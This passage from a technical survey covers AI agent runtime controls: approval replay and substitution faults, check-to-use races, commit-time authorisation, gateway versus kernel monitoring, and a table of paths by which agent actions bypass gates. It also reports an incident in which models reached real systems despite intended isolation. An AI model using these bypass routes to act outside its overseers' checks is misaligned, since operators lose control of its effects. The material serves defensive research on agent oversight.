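In each case the verdict comes before the payment, so a test that checks only the order of events passes. The simplified TLA+ gate couldn't detect the changed amount either, because it identifies a refund only by its run and key.

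*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories for faults of this general kind that the makers of three agent products have since fixed. In five of them, something changed after the approval. For example, the agent OpenClaw ran a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the product ran. Cursor's installation dialog, for instance, showed a command but hid its arguments. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so they are weak evidence of how common such faults are in other products.

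### Measuring the gap between check and use

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined the 66 user tasks in AgentDojo that need at least two tool calls. They judged that 56 could go wrong if data changed between a call that reads it and a later call that relies on it. They then tested three defences.

| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt rewriting | A model rewords the request to discourage risky sequences of calls | Vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53 |
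| Monitoring | A program looks for pairs of calls that a model has labelled as risky | It detected 14% of the vulnerable plans |
| Tool fusion | The runtime combines a risky pair into one tool, so the model doesn't have to think between the calls | The average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

With all three defences, the share of executed runs containing a flaw fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of about three tasks. The 12% is hard to reconcile with the hand labelling, in which 55 of the 66 plans were marked vulnerable. It may include only the flaws that the monitor caught, since 14% of 55 is about eight plans, or 12% of 66. If so, both percentages leave out most of the vulnerable runs.

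Tool fusion had a much larger effect, but it still left a gap of 0.07 seconds. A change that arrives during that gap has the same consequences as before.

In *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi (2026) describes Lilienthal and Hong's paper as the first dedicated study of these faults in language-model agents. Rashidi reports that later work found the same race condition in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites. It occurs because a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

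### Which runtimes run exactly what a person approved

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill examined the approval features of ten agent runtimes in *Approve What, Exactly?*, an audit from October 2026. They ran test programs against nine and reviewed the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. They replaced the model with a stub, so the results describe only the runtimes.

Kodathala and colleagues paused a run for approval and then tried to change the action before it ran. They distinguished between someone who can only resume the run through its documented interface and someone who can also write to the database that stores the run. They also tried to reuse an approval by repeating the call, by restoring an earlier copy of the run and resuming it again, and by applying the approval to another call.

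| Approval mechanism | Can the action change after approval? | Can one approval run it twice? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | No | Yes, after restoring an earlier state |
| LangGraph 1.2.15 | Yes | Yes, after restoring an earlier state |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Only with write access to the database | Yes, after restoring an earlier state |
| Agno 3.1.3 | Yes | Yes, after restoring an earlier state |
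| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | Yes, through the message history that the caller supplies | Yes, after restoring an earlier state |
| CrewAI 1.15.27, hook before each tool | Yes, through a later hook (low severity) | No |
| AutoGen 0.7.5, approval of code | No | No |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | No | Not applicable |

The OpenAI kit compares the resumed call's arguments with the approved ones and rejects the call if they differ. Khan found that an earlier version of the same kit let parallel actions run during an approval pause, so a runtime can protect the approved action and still fail to pause the others.

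Five of the runtimes record an approval's use only in the run's state, so restoring an earlier state makes the approval valid again. An attacker could do this deliberately to repeat the approved action, or an operator could repeat it by accident when restoring a backup after a crash. The CrewAI and AutoGen mechanisms avoid the problem by asking for new approval for every call.

Earlier research reported that Agno versions up to 3.0.9 let a caller replace an approved action. Kodathala and colleagues found that the same substitution still worked in 3.0.10 and 3.1.3. Version 3.1.3 did stop a simple repeat of an approved call, which earlier 3.0 releases ran twice.

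The audit covered four other properties:

- *Limits on requests.* None of the seven mechanisms that the researchers could measure limited the number of pending approvals. In five runtimes, a single model turn raised 20.
- *Verifiable records.* From their reading of the interfaces, no runtime produces a signed record that an outsider could check.
- *Display.* Runtimes with structured arguments generally leave it to the developer to show them accurately.
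- *Independence from the agent.* Every approval function that runs inside the agent's process fails by definition, because the researchers assume that an attacker controls that process. This is a reasonable assumption about a hijacked machine but harsher than an operator needs if the concern is ordinary software faults.

An approval can cover only what the approver saw. In a test of MCP's approval forms, a server sent identical approval requests for two payments, one of 10 and one of 10,000 to a different account, and both went ahead after the user accepted. MCP passes the test for altered actions because nothing changed after the approval, but the user couldn't tell which payment they were approving.

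Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway that generates the approval screen from the call itself. The user's phone signs a digest (a short fingerprint) of the call, and the gateway then runs its own stored copy instead of whatever the agent resubmits. In simulations, attackers could always replace the action, replay it or redirect it to a new recipient when the approval didn't name it, but all of these attacks failed against the gateway.

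The researchers also used Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of security protocols, to show that each approval in a model of the gateway allows at most one action to run. Proving that the person approved that action required three further assumptions: the person decides from the generated details rather than the agent's explanation, nobody else can register the first phone, and the approval page shows the same call that the phone signs. When they removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

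### Rechecking permission at the moment of effect

Running a stored copy keeps the amount from changing, but the copy contains no information about whether the bank has since reversed the charge or the manager has changed their mind. Under Santos-Grueiro's *commit-time authorisation*, the service that performs the effect checks the approval again, in the same indivisible step as the effect. It proceeds only if one justification meets all of these conditions:

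- The approval is still in force.
- The facts it relied on, such as the version of a customer record, are still current.
- Any steps it had to wait for are complete.
- It covers exactly this operation, target and content.
- Nobody has cancelled or replaced the branch of the run that requests the effect.

A single justification has to meet all the conditions, because checking each condition separately can let an action run without a valid approval. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 when the customer's record is at version 7. The record then changes to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for the new version but soon revokes it. A service that checks only whether each condition is met by some justification will find that approval 3 is still in force and that approval 4 is for the current version. It will then proceed, although no approval in force covers version 8.

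Even if a program rereads the approval just before the write, the approval can still be revoked before the write happens. Santos-Grueiro tested a program that reread both the approval service and the ticket service before changing a ticket. When someone revoked the approval after the reread but before the change, the unauthorised change went through in all 15 runs.

If one service stores both the approvals and the data, it can lock them while it checks and writes. If they belong to different services, the approval service can instead issue a *reservation*:

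1. It checks the justification and issues a reservation for the exact effect, with the resource's version, an expiry time and a single-use number.
2. In one transaction, the resource service checks the version and expiry, marks the number as used, and makes the change.

A reservation can stay valid after the approval behind it has ended. Suppose the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time. The approval service may set the expiry using a clock that is ε fast, and the resource service may check it using a clock that is ε slow, so the change can happen up to τ + 2ε seconds after the reservation was issued. With a one-second reservation and clocks accurate to 10 milliseconds, a revocation could have no effect for up to 1.02 seconds.

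Shorter reservations reduce this delay but expire more often. When 16 workers shared one client process, the median time between issuing and using a reservation was 342 milliseconds, so almost none worked if they expired after 100 milliseconds. When reservations lasted ten seconds, every change to a separate record succeeded. When all 16 workers tried to change the same record, only one succeeded, because its change made the record version in the other reservations out of date.

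Santos-Grueiro also added the check to LangChain's unmodified approval component. In tests where the approval or the data changed while the run was paused, LangChain on its own applied all 28 unauthorised writes, and the added check blocked all 28 in matching runs. It also blocked some writes that a person would probably have wanted. When a model requested two changes to one ticket and both received approval while the ticket was at version 7, the first change advanced the version, so the check blocked the second. If the policy named only the fields an approval depends on, instead of the whole ticket's version, the check would block fewer such writes.

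### What the Lean proofs cover

The Lean proofs about commit-time authorisation concern a model of the system. In that model, the service never combines parts of different justifications, and every change it makes has a justification that is complete and current when the change happens. A reservation works only once and only for the effect it names.

The result about changes assumes that every write goes through the protected service and that no other step can come between the check and the write. Lean also checked examples in which removing either assumption allows an unauthorised change. A further result establishes that the approval behind each change was given for the resource's current version, but it requires the approval and resource services to issue honest claims with unique identifiers. Santos-Grueiro acknowledges that neither of the two prototypes with separate services meets this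 requirement as defined in the model.

The proofs don't establish that a policy lists every relevant fact. If the refund policy never mentions reversed charges, the gate will pay Alice a second time with a valid justification. The proofs also don't cover crash recovery, policy changes or whether the Python services behave like the model.

### Revoking permission after a person has approved

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested a simpler recheck in a runtime for MCP-style tools. Each action needs a *grant*, a stored permission for a particular caller, operation and resource, and some actions also need a person's approval. When the approval arrives, the runtime uses it up and rechecks the current grants before acting. If an administrator has revoked the grant in the meantime, the action does not run, despite the approval.

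This runtime and an independently written gateway with the same rules each blocked all 18 violations in Liu's benchmark and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. In a configuration without grants, 11 violations succeeded when the operator accepted every approval prompt. When the operator declined every high-risk prompt, three violations still succeeded and only 14 legitimate tasks finished.

Liu designed the cases around the eight rules that both systems enforce, which makes the perfect scores less impressive. The single-use protection works only within one process and does not survive a crash. Two copies of the runtime that don't share records could each accept the same approval.

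### When the outcome goes beyond the approved call

An approval can be current and match the call exactly, yet not cover everything the call does. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks invoice 4711 as paid. The update sets off a *trigger*, a rule stored in the database, and the trigger inserts a notification that nobody approved. The database reports success, and later steps continue as if only the invoice had changed.

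The EffectMatch system compares the list of changes that the application approved in advance (A) with the list of changes that actually occurred (E). It counts repeated changes, so an update that was approved once but happens twice is a mismatch.

- If the record of changes is complete and E = A, the outcome is exact and the workflow continues.
- If the record is complete and E ≠ A, the outcome has diverged.
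- If EffectMatch can't establish that the record is complete, the outcome is indeterminate.

With a database, EffectMatch runs the command in an open transaction, collects every change, including those made by triggers, and rolls everything back unless E = A. A remote payment service usually offers no such trial run, so EffectMatch can instead restrict the request beforehand and inspect the result afterwards. If the result differs from what was approved or can't be determined, EffectMatch stops later steps from relying on the payment, but it can't take the money back.

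On three database tasks, the researchers used triggers to add, remove or alter data without changing the agent's command. A checker that examined only the command committed all 27 faulty results, while EffectMatch rejected them all. Both committed all nine correct results. On 206 business tasks, EffectMatch kept all 618 correct runs and rejected every omitted or duplicated write that changed the outcome.

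But for those 206 tasks, list A came from an earlier correct run, and a new request wouldn't have one. In a separate test on 12 business tasks, the researchers worked out list A beforehand from the request and the business rules, and EffectMatch again rejected every mismatch. A company would have to write such rules for each kind of task, and they would have to cover side effects that its staff may not know about.

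### Several agents, one shared record

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) studies what happens when several agents read and change the same data. In one example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds preparing a flight booking, while the user moves the trip to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for the wrong date, 14 June, even though no component has failed.

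Khan calls this *stale generation*. It occurs if agent i reads a value, another agent j changes it, and i then commits work based on the old value:

read time of i < write time of j < write time of i

Databases have the same problem, but their transactions are often short. Suppose other agents change a record once a minute on average, at random times. The probability of at least one change within t seconds is 1 − e^(−t/60), which is about 0.02% for a 10-millisecond database transaction and 39% for an agent that spends 30 seconds on model calls.

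Database designers have several remedies for such conflicts, but they work less well with agents.

| Remedy | What happens with agents |
|---|---|
| Lock the data until the work is finished | Nobody else can change the data, but other agents may have to wait through a whole model call |
| Let each agent work from a *snapshot*, a fixed copy of the data | The agent has a consistent view, but the view can be out of date when it commits |
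| Check at the end whether the data changed, and start again if it did | This works if all effects wait for the check, at the cost of more model calls |
| Undo work that relied on a cancelled operation | This can restore records, but it can't recall an e-mail or a payment |

The last remedy fails in what Khan calls a *causal cascade*. Suppose one agent proposes a refund, a second agent tells the customer it is coming, and a supervisor then cancels the proposal. A database would normally cancel the dependent work too, but the customer already has the message. The runtime therefore has to hold the message until nobody can cancel the proposal, or cancel the second agent's work before that agent sends anything.

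Two other conflicts are more specific to agents. A tool can disappear while the model is planning to use it, and a runtime can carry out two effects in a different order than the agent intended. Khan demonstrated this reordering in LangGraph's standard component for running tools.

Preventing stale generation added less overhead than people commonly assume. Checking a snapshot at the end increased token use by about 8% on one workload, while locking cost up to 1.6 times as much as no protection with one model and 2.3 times as much with another. Without protection, stale generation occurred in 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on the workload. Khan designed the workloads at 1% and 100% to produce those results, so none of the three figures is an estimate of how often stale generation happens in practice. Depending on the agent's role, fresh data would have changed its decision in anywhere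 from none to all of the flagged cases.

Khan used Verus to prove that locking and a strict form of snapshot checking prevent stale generation. The default form skips the check for operations that write nothing to shared data, and it missed some stale generation on one workload. It could also skip the check for an agent that only sends an e-mail. A separate runtime tracks how pieces of work depend on each other. It prevented causal cascades in all 120 live sessions in which a supervisor withdrew a plan. Khan tested the protections against missing tools and reordered effects only in code, without live agents.

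To prevent the mistaken flight booking, the runtime would have to check the trip date again immediately before sending the booking request. If the airline's system is not part of the same transaction as the trip record, the user could still change the date between that check and the booking.

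## Which actions reach the gate, and what happens at remote services

Khan's proofs about SoundGate apply only to effects that the agent's tools submit to it, and every other guarantee about a gate has the same condition. Zheng and Yang (2026), in *CONTINUITY*, point out that an e-mail tool, a web request, a browser, a shell and a remote agent can all send out the same data. A rule against leaking customer records therefore has to cover every way of sending them. Zheng and Yang assume this coverage in their system. Developers can measure coverage and enforce much of it on their own machines, but they have far less control over tools on another company's servers.

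### Fifteen paths and eight placements

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can become an effect. The list is based on how real runtimes behave, and two AI models helped propose and review candidates. It is an inventory, so it doesn't prove that no other paths exist.

They consider eight placements of a control:

- no control at all, as a baseline
- a *gateway*, which is a separate program that checks calls on their way to tool servers, in three versions: on its own, with other network access blocked, and with tool servers on the same machine routed through it as well
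- checks inside the runtime, also in three versions: the runtime's permission system, that system plus a gateway, and a policy engine
- a control in the operating system's kernel, which performs file, process and network operations for every program.

An action is *checked* if it passes a point where the control makes a decision. It is *bypassed* if it takes effect without reaching a decision point or a block, and *prevented* if something outside the policy, such as a network filter, stops it. These terms describe coverage, not whether the decision was correct, so a control that wrongly approves a refund has still checked it.

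The table gives the predicted outcomes. "Depends" means the outcome varies with how the developer set up the system. With no control, the agent bypasses everything, and the predictions are the same for all three placements inside the runtime.

| Path | Gateway | Gateway, other network access blocked | The same, with local tool servers routed through it | Inside the runtime | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
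| Tool that changes only the runtime's memory | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Bypassed |
| Direct file or network operation by the runtime's own code | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Subprocess that ends with its tool call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked |
| Direct connection to an outside service | Bypassed | Prevented | Prevented | Bypassed | Checked |
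| Helper program on the same machine | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Tool server reached over the web protocol HTTP | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool server reached through input and output pipes | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
| Tool server reached through another local channel | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked | Checked | Checked |
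| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Sub-agent | Depends | Depends | Depends | Depends | Checked |
| Job handed to a scheduler or similar service | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Depends |
| Process that outlives its tool call | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |
| Model output that the runtime acts on without a tool call | Bypassed | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
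| Protocol request other than a tool call | Depends | Depends | Depends | Bypassed | Checked |
| Request from a tool server back to the runtime | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Bypassed | Checked |

Five paths bypass a gate placed anywhere above the kernel: direct operations by the runtime's own code, helper programs, scheduled jobs, processes that outlive their tool calls, and requests from tool servers. For example, the runtime can check the command that starts a background process, but it makes no further check when that process opens a file an hour later.

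Toyoda and colleagues conclude that combining controls above the kernel lets them inspect more details without covering more paths. This is true of the five paths but not in general. Checks inside the runtime cover subprocesses, and a gateway with a network block prevents direct connections, so using both covers more than either alone. The predictions for runtime checks combined with a gateway also look too pessimistic in one row. They say a tool that itself calls a tool server bypasses the controls, although a gateway alone might check that call.

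### Comparing the control's records with the kernel's

A control's log doesn't include actions that never reached the control. If a gateway refuses ten bad refunds and an eleventh goes out over a direct connection, the log contains ten refusals and no sign of a problem. The paper guardscope, which shares its name with a measurement tool, therefore compares the log with an independent record from a sensor in the kernel.

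A run has four steps:

1. The tool starts the agent runtime, the control and the kernel sensor.
2. It attempts an action that the policy must refuse. The run continues only if the control refuses the action and logs the refusal, because a program that has started may not yet be enforcing anything.
3. It performs a fixed set of 15 actions without a model, so every run contains the same actions.
4. It matches the control's decisions with the operations that the kernel performed.

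If the kernel record contains an action for which the control made no decision, the control was bypassed. If the log contains a refusal but the kernel performed the action anyway, guardscope reports that the refusal failed.

With a gateway from Microsoft's agent governance toolkit, only calls to tool servers over HTTP received a decision. Blocking other network access prevented both direct connections, as the kernel record confirmed. Runtime checks combined with the gateway covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions (file writes, process launches, direct connections and attempts to read credentials) ran without any check.

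ActPlane, a kernel-level control, had almost the opposite coverage. It checked seven of the eight actions that the runtime and gateway had missed, and it killed one process at launch. It missed all seven tool calls and one network action. A kernel-level control could in principle have checked all of these, but ActPlane monitors only certain operations. Combining the results of the two separate runs, 14 of the 15 actions would have been checked.

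The 15 actions test only four of the 15 paths: direct operations by the runtime's code, direct connections, and tool servers reached over HTTP or through pipes. The table's other rows, including all the entries marked "Depends", are based on reasoning about the design. Of the five paths that escape every placement above the kernel, the runs tested only direct operations. The predictions for the other four are plausible, since a control can't check an action that never passes through it, but nobody has yet confirmed them with test runs.

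According to the predictions in the table, checks inside the runtime cover subprocesses, so the process launches also need an explanation. Toyoda and colleagues do not count these launches as tests of the subprocess path, presumably because the test starts them without a tool call.

The simplest gateway gave the same counts on two runtimes, which suggests that its coverage depends on where it is placed and not on one runtime's code. The results don't measure the quality of any control's decisions, and they include only one refusal for ActPlane.

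### Seeing more actions and understanding them less

The kernel sees the most paths but knows the least about each action. Suppose the agent tries to refund Bob $900.

| Where the control is | What it can read about the refund |
|---|---|
| Runtime's permission system | The refund tool, its arguments and the conversation it belongs to |
| Gateway | The content of the request, including Bob's name and the amount |
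| Policy engine inside the runtime | The argument values, but not the tool's name or the conversation |
| Kernel | A process, its history and the address it contacts |

A gateway can enforce a rule such as "refunds over $500 need a manager", but a kernel control can't, because it has no access to the refund amount. A kernel control also has to separate the agent's operations from those of unrelated programs on the same machine. It can, however, enforce a cruder rule, such as "only the gateway may contact the payment service". The two rules work well together because the kernel's rule forces refunds through the gateway, which can read the amount.

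Kernel controls are also harder to deploy. They must run on the same machine as the agent, and ActPlane's programs failed to load on two other kernel versions that Toyoda and colleagues tried.

Kairos, by Hempel and colleagues, takes a middle position. It works at the boundary of the agent's virtual machine, where tool calls, shell commands and scripts written by the agent all appear as file or network operations. It also decrypts web traffic, so it can read the amount of a refund however the agent sends it. But it can't determine the agent's reason for the refund, and it may lose track of where a value came from if the agent disguises the value.

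Hempel and colleagues therefore separate *confinement*, which ensures that effects leave only through the monitor, from *authorisation*, the choice of which effects to release. They guarantee confinement even for a fully hostile agent, provided that the monitored channels are the only ways out and that the host and the monitor work correctly. They don't guarantee authorisation, because it depends on the policy and on the model or person who judges doubtful cases.

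### From wrapper functions to kernel filters

The simplest way to send effects through a gate is to put each tool inside a wrapper function that calls the gate first. This works until a developer adds a tool and forgets the wrapper. The operating system can make that mistake harmless by blocking the tool's ways of acting without going through the gate. Khan built and tested several ways of doing this for SoundGate.

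| Method | What it covers | What it leaves open | A tool without a wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapper function | Tools that the developer wraps | Any tool that the developer forgets | Fails open: the effect happens |
| Wrapper plus a program that scans the code | Direct calls to functions registered as having effects | Calls chosen while the program runs, and calls inside other people's libraries | Fails open if the scan misses it |
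| Isolated network in which only the gate is reachable | All network traffic from the process | Shared files, local communication between programs, and shared memory | Fails closed for network effects |
| Kernel filter on network calls | Connections and messages to any address except the gate's | The same local channels | Fails closed for network effects |
| Filter on system calls (seccomp) | File writes, local sockets and shared memory | Nothing among the three channels tested, but it also blocks legitimate file writes | Fails closed |
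| File rules (Landlock) | Writes outside a permitted folder | Reads, and systems where the feature is off | Fails closed for those writes |

Khan reran the repair tests for the five Python frameworks inside an isolated network. SoundGate still blocked every violation it was built to block, and an unwrapped tool tried to contact an outside address and failed. In a separate test, an unconfined stand-in tool wrote a file, opened a local socket and created shared memory. With the system-call filter on, all three actions were blocked.

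Wrappers alone fail open, so the unwrapped refund tool pays customers and nothing looks wrong. An isolated network fails closed, and the developer learns of the mistake from an error the first time someone uses the tool. Khan excludes tools that exploit a kernel flaw or gain extra privileges, since either could defeat the filters.

An isolated tool can't contact the payment service, even after the gate has released a refund. If the operator adds the service to the permitted addresses, a tool that someone forgot to wrap can also contact it, without going through the gate. The gate, or a proxy that accepts only released requests, therefore has to make the payment. It should also hold the only copy of the payment service's key, so that other programs can't make payments even if they can reach the service.

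A program that passes requests on can also alter them. In an example from Zheng and Yang, a gateway approves a payment to a merchant under a short name, and another component translates that name into a bank account. If that component substitutes an attacker's account and signs the result, the signature proves only who produced the request. Zheng and Yang's system therefore requires a trusted directory to confirm that the name and the account match. The system let through no harmful effects in 2,560 simulated attacks, while the strongest of the configurations that lacked some checks let one through in 65.6% of them. Zheng and Yang designed the attacks around the faults that their system addresses, so the simulations test the system's logic but don't estimate how often real attacks would succeed.

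Operators also have to test that the isolation works. Khan's test of the file rules first forbids every write and confirms that a write fails, so a system without the feature can't pass.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it available. Anthropic believes the intended isolation would have prevented the incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that neither the company nor its evaluation partner knew of the misconfiguration, and that checking all internet paths beforehand would have helped reveal it.

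### Tools that run on the provider's servers

A *hosted tool* runs on the model provider's servers, not in the developer's runtime. Local isolation can't block its effects, because the developer's machine sends only a request to the model. An agent that uses a remote model must be able to send such requests. Khan's isolated runs avoided the problem by using scripted models. Hempel and colleagues treat the connection to the model provider as internal to the agent, so Kairos would not detect a refund that the provider's servers issued while answering a request.

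According to OpenAI's documentation, its tool guardrails apply only to function tools that the developer defines, so a developer could easily overestimate what a local check covers.

| Kind of tool | Where it runs | Do tool guardrails apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Function tool | Developer's runtime | Yes |
| Built-in computer, shell and patch tools | Developer's side | No |
| Handoff to another agent | Developer's runtime | No |
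| Agent used as a tool | Developer's runtime | The kit offers no direct setting for them |
| Hosted tools, such as file search, code interpreter and hosted MCP | OpenAI's servers by default | No |

The rows on handoffs and agents used as tools come from the Japanese edition of OpenAI's guide. An unguarded shell gives the agent a second route to a refund, but the shell runs on the developer's side, so network isolation and kernel filters can still block that route. With a hosted tool, the developer has to rely on the provider's controls.

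For hosted MCP tools, the main control is an approval request. OpenAI's servers contact the tool server directly, but by default OpenAI asks the developer's application for approval before sharing any data with that server. The request contains the tool's name and arguments, and each approval covers one call. The application could run its own policy check on those arguments and approve the call only if the check passes. OpenAI would hold the call until the application decides, but the developer has to trust OpenAI to wait.

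Developers can switch approval off for selected tools or for a whole server to save time. The model may then make several calls during one request, and the application receives a list of them with their arguments and results. If one of the calls was a refund, the list is useful for an audit but comes too late to prevent the payment. If the developer has turned storage on, OpenAI logs the data sent to MCP servers and keeps it for 30 days, unless the organisation has a zero-data-retention agreement.

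Approving a call doesn't guarantee what the tool server will do with it. OpenAI has not verified remote MCP servers and warns that they may change a tool's behaviour unexpectedly. Its system also reuses the list of tools from earlier in a conversation, so someone may approve a call based on an outdated description. OpenAI recommends servers run by the service itself, such as Stripe's own server for Stripe payments, over servers run by an intermediary.

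A developer can often avoid the hosted route. According to OpenAI's *Integrations and observability*, a runtime that connects to an MCP server itself manages the connection, the approvals and the network boundaries. A local gate can then hold the call, so a direct connection is the better choice for a tool that moves money.

Stopping hosted work also requires the provider's cooperation. When an agent runs in one of OpenAI's sandboxes, closing the stream of progress messages does not cancel the task. A request to delete the session can fail while the agent is finishing its work, and the application then has to wait and try again. If an operator's screen showed "cancelled" as soon as the stream closed and a refund then went out, that would break the barrier contract's stop clause.

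Recovery software has a similar limitation. According to Temporal's *OpenAI Agents SDK integration*, hosted tools run as part of the model call, so Temporal can't record a hosted refund as a separate step. If the refund goes through but the reply to the model call is lost, Temporal may retry the whole call, and the model may request the refund again.

### Eight anomalies at the service boundary

A gate can control when a request leaves, but the outcome also depends on what the receiving service does and reports. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that books a trip on a budget of €1,500. It books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget by €100. The agent cancels the hotel and is left with a flight ticket it can't return.

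A gate that compares each booking separately with the budget would approve both. A gate that keeps a running total could refuse the second, but only if it receives the price before the agent books, so the service has to offer a quote or a hold that expires.

Trofimov and Novikov identify eight anomalies of this kind and work out what a service must supply to rule out each one. Their model records what actually happened separately from the information available to the runtime.

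| Anomaly | Example | What the service must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated effect | The reply to a refund is lost, and a retry pays again | A way to recognise a repeated request |
| Missing effect | The runtime assumes that an unconfirmed refund succeeded and closes the case | A reliable report of the outcome, and a joint commit if several effects belong together |
| Orphaned compensation | The runtime reverses a payment that may never have happened | The payment's outcome before the reversal |
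| Residue | The agent cancels a trip but can't return the flight | A working way to undo the effect, or to delay it |
| Premature effect | A job offer goes out, and the manager then refuses to approve it | A quote, a trial run or a temporary hold |
| Contaminated effect | Invitations name a room whose booking the agent later cancels | Stable identifiers that reveal the dependency, and control over when an effect becomes final |
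| Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible changes to the same file | Control over the order, or a declaration that order doesn't matter |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the company later withdraws | Control over who can see the effect and when |

A local gate can prevent some of these anomalies with little help from the service, for example by holding the job offer until the manager decides. This doesn't work if the agent needs the other party's reaction before it can continue. An agent negotiating a price has to send an offer to find out whether the seller will accept it.

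None of the six agent systems that Trofimov and Novikov reviewed covers all eight anomalies. Several rely on information that their own developers wrote about each tool, such as whether the system can undo a call. That information may be accurate, but another runtime can't obtain it from the tool.

### Four things a runtime can't fix alone

Trofimov and Novikov also derive four limits on what any runtime can guarantee if it can only send requests to a service and receive replies.

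The limit that matters most for payments concerns unknown outcomes. Suppose a refund request gets no reply, and the service offers neither a way to query the outcome nor a key that makes a retry return the original result. As in the crash experiments, retrying may pay twice and assuming success may leave the customer without the money. The runtime's other choices are no better:

- It can try to reverse the refund, and may charge the customer for money they never received.
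- It can abandon the task without a reversal, and may leave an unwanted refund in place.
- It can wait, and never finish the task.

No choice available to the runtime both completes the task and rules out an error, so a better runtime can't remove the problem. The remote service can remove it by providing a durable confirmation, a status query like the one in Xu's experiments, or a retry that returns the first result.

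A second limit is that if two agents send irreversible effects whose order matters, no general method can repair the result afterwards. Something both agents share has to put the effects in order before they happen.

Reversing an action also can't reverse what outsiders have already done in response. If a company withdraws an offer, the supplier may already have ordered materials because of it. The only general protection is to delay when the supplier sees the offer.

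Finally, as Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge for Atomix, a runtime can't guarantee that several irreversible effects at different services either all happen or none do. That would require each service to support a preparation step, in which it guarantees that it can complete its part and then waits for a joint decision.

Trofimov and Novikov leave formal proofs of the four limits for later work. Their arguments are short and convincing, and those about unknown outcomes and joint commits apply well-known database results to agent tools. They only conjecture that the three groups in their catalogue (uncertain outcomes, the structure of a workflow, and interaction with others) cover every failure their model can express.

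### What MCP tools declare

An agent runtime could adapt its checks to each service if tools described these capabilities in a standard form. MCP lets a server attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool: whether it only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it interacts with the outside world. The hints are optional and nothing enforces them.

The hints express none of the eight required capabilities in full. The hint about repetition comes closest, but it doesn't provide a key that the service can use to recognise a repeated request. No hint specifies how the runtime can query an outcome, undo an effect or place a temporary hold. A server can offer these features through a tool's ordinary inputs, but a developer then has to learn how each tool provides them.

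A newer, experimental MCP feature called *tasks* gives the caller a lasting reference to a piece of work, which it can use to check whether the work has finished. This helps when an outcome is unknown, but if the reply containing the reference is lost, the runtime still can't determine whether anything happened. Cancelling a task asks the server to stop but does not undo what it has already done.

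In July 2026, Trofimov and Novikov contacted 9,234 remote servers in the official MCP registry to measure how servers use the hints. Of these, 4,838 returned tool lists, which contained 98,291 tools in total. At least one hint was set for 74.0% of the tools, but a single publisher supplied 45.0% of all the tools and filled in all four hints for every one. Without that publisher, the share with any hint fell to 52.8%.

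The hint about destroying data is meaningful only for tools that can change something. Only 12.9% of tools had a meaningful value for it, and 3.1% declared that they could destroy data. A gate that required approval only for tools declared destructive would hold calls to about one tool in 32. The census doesn't show how many other tools can destroy data, because the researchers didn't call any tools or compare the hints with actual behaviour.

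A service may also have a protection that no hint describes, such as a payment service's ability to detect repeated requests. A developer can find out about it from the service's documentation or test environment, but a runtime that relies on the hints alone can't make use of it.

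## What changes when live models drive the system

The proofs about gates don't rely on any assumption about the agent, so they hold for every proposal that reaches the gate, whichever model makes it. But the model affects how often a flaw in the runtime causes harm, how often the gate has to refuse a proposal, and what the agent tries after a refusal.

### How often models set up the leak

The approval leak can occur only when the model requests several tool calls in one turn, because some frameworks run the other calls while one waits for a person's approval. Khan measured how often five models combine a consequential call, such as a transfer or a deletion, with at least one harmless lookup. Each model attempted ten tasks 100 times each, and every task had one consequential tool and two read-only ones. The test never executed the consequential call.

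| Model | Runs that combined the calls | Highest rate on one task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 75% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, served by Together AI | 8% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, served by Google | 2% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4-flash, served by DeepSeek | 0% | 0% |

The percentages count only runs in which the model called the consequential tool.

The company that serves a model can also affect the rate. Gemini, DeepSeek and Llama models almost never combined calls when Khan reached them through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other providers. In 90 trials without the consequential tool, they never combined two harmless lookups either, whereas GPT-4o did so in 12 of 15, so the presence of the consequential tool doesn't explain the result. Through Together AI, the same Llama model combined calls in 8% of runs. A developer who changes providers could therefore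 start triggering the leak without changing the model or the code.

### Live runs with and without a gate

Khan then connected four live models to LangGraph and ran three of the tasks 100 times each per model. The test workflow had an approval prompt on one branch and the task's consequential action on another. Without a gate, the action went ahead during the approval pause in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama, 26 with Claude and none with DeepSeek, for a total of 215 leaks in 1,200 runs. With SoundGate in front of the action, no run leaked.

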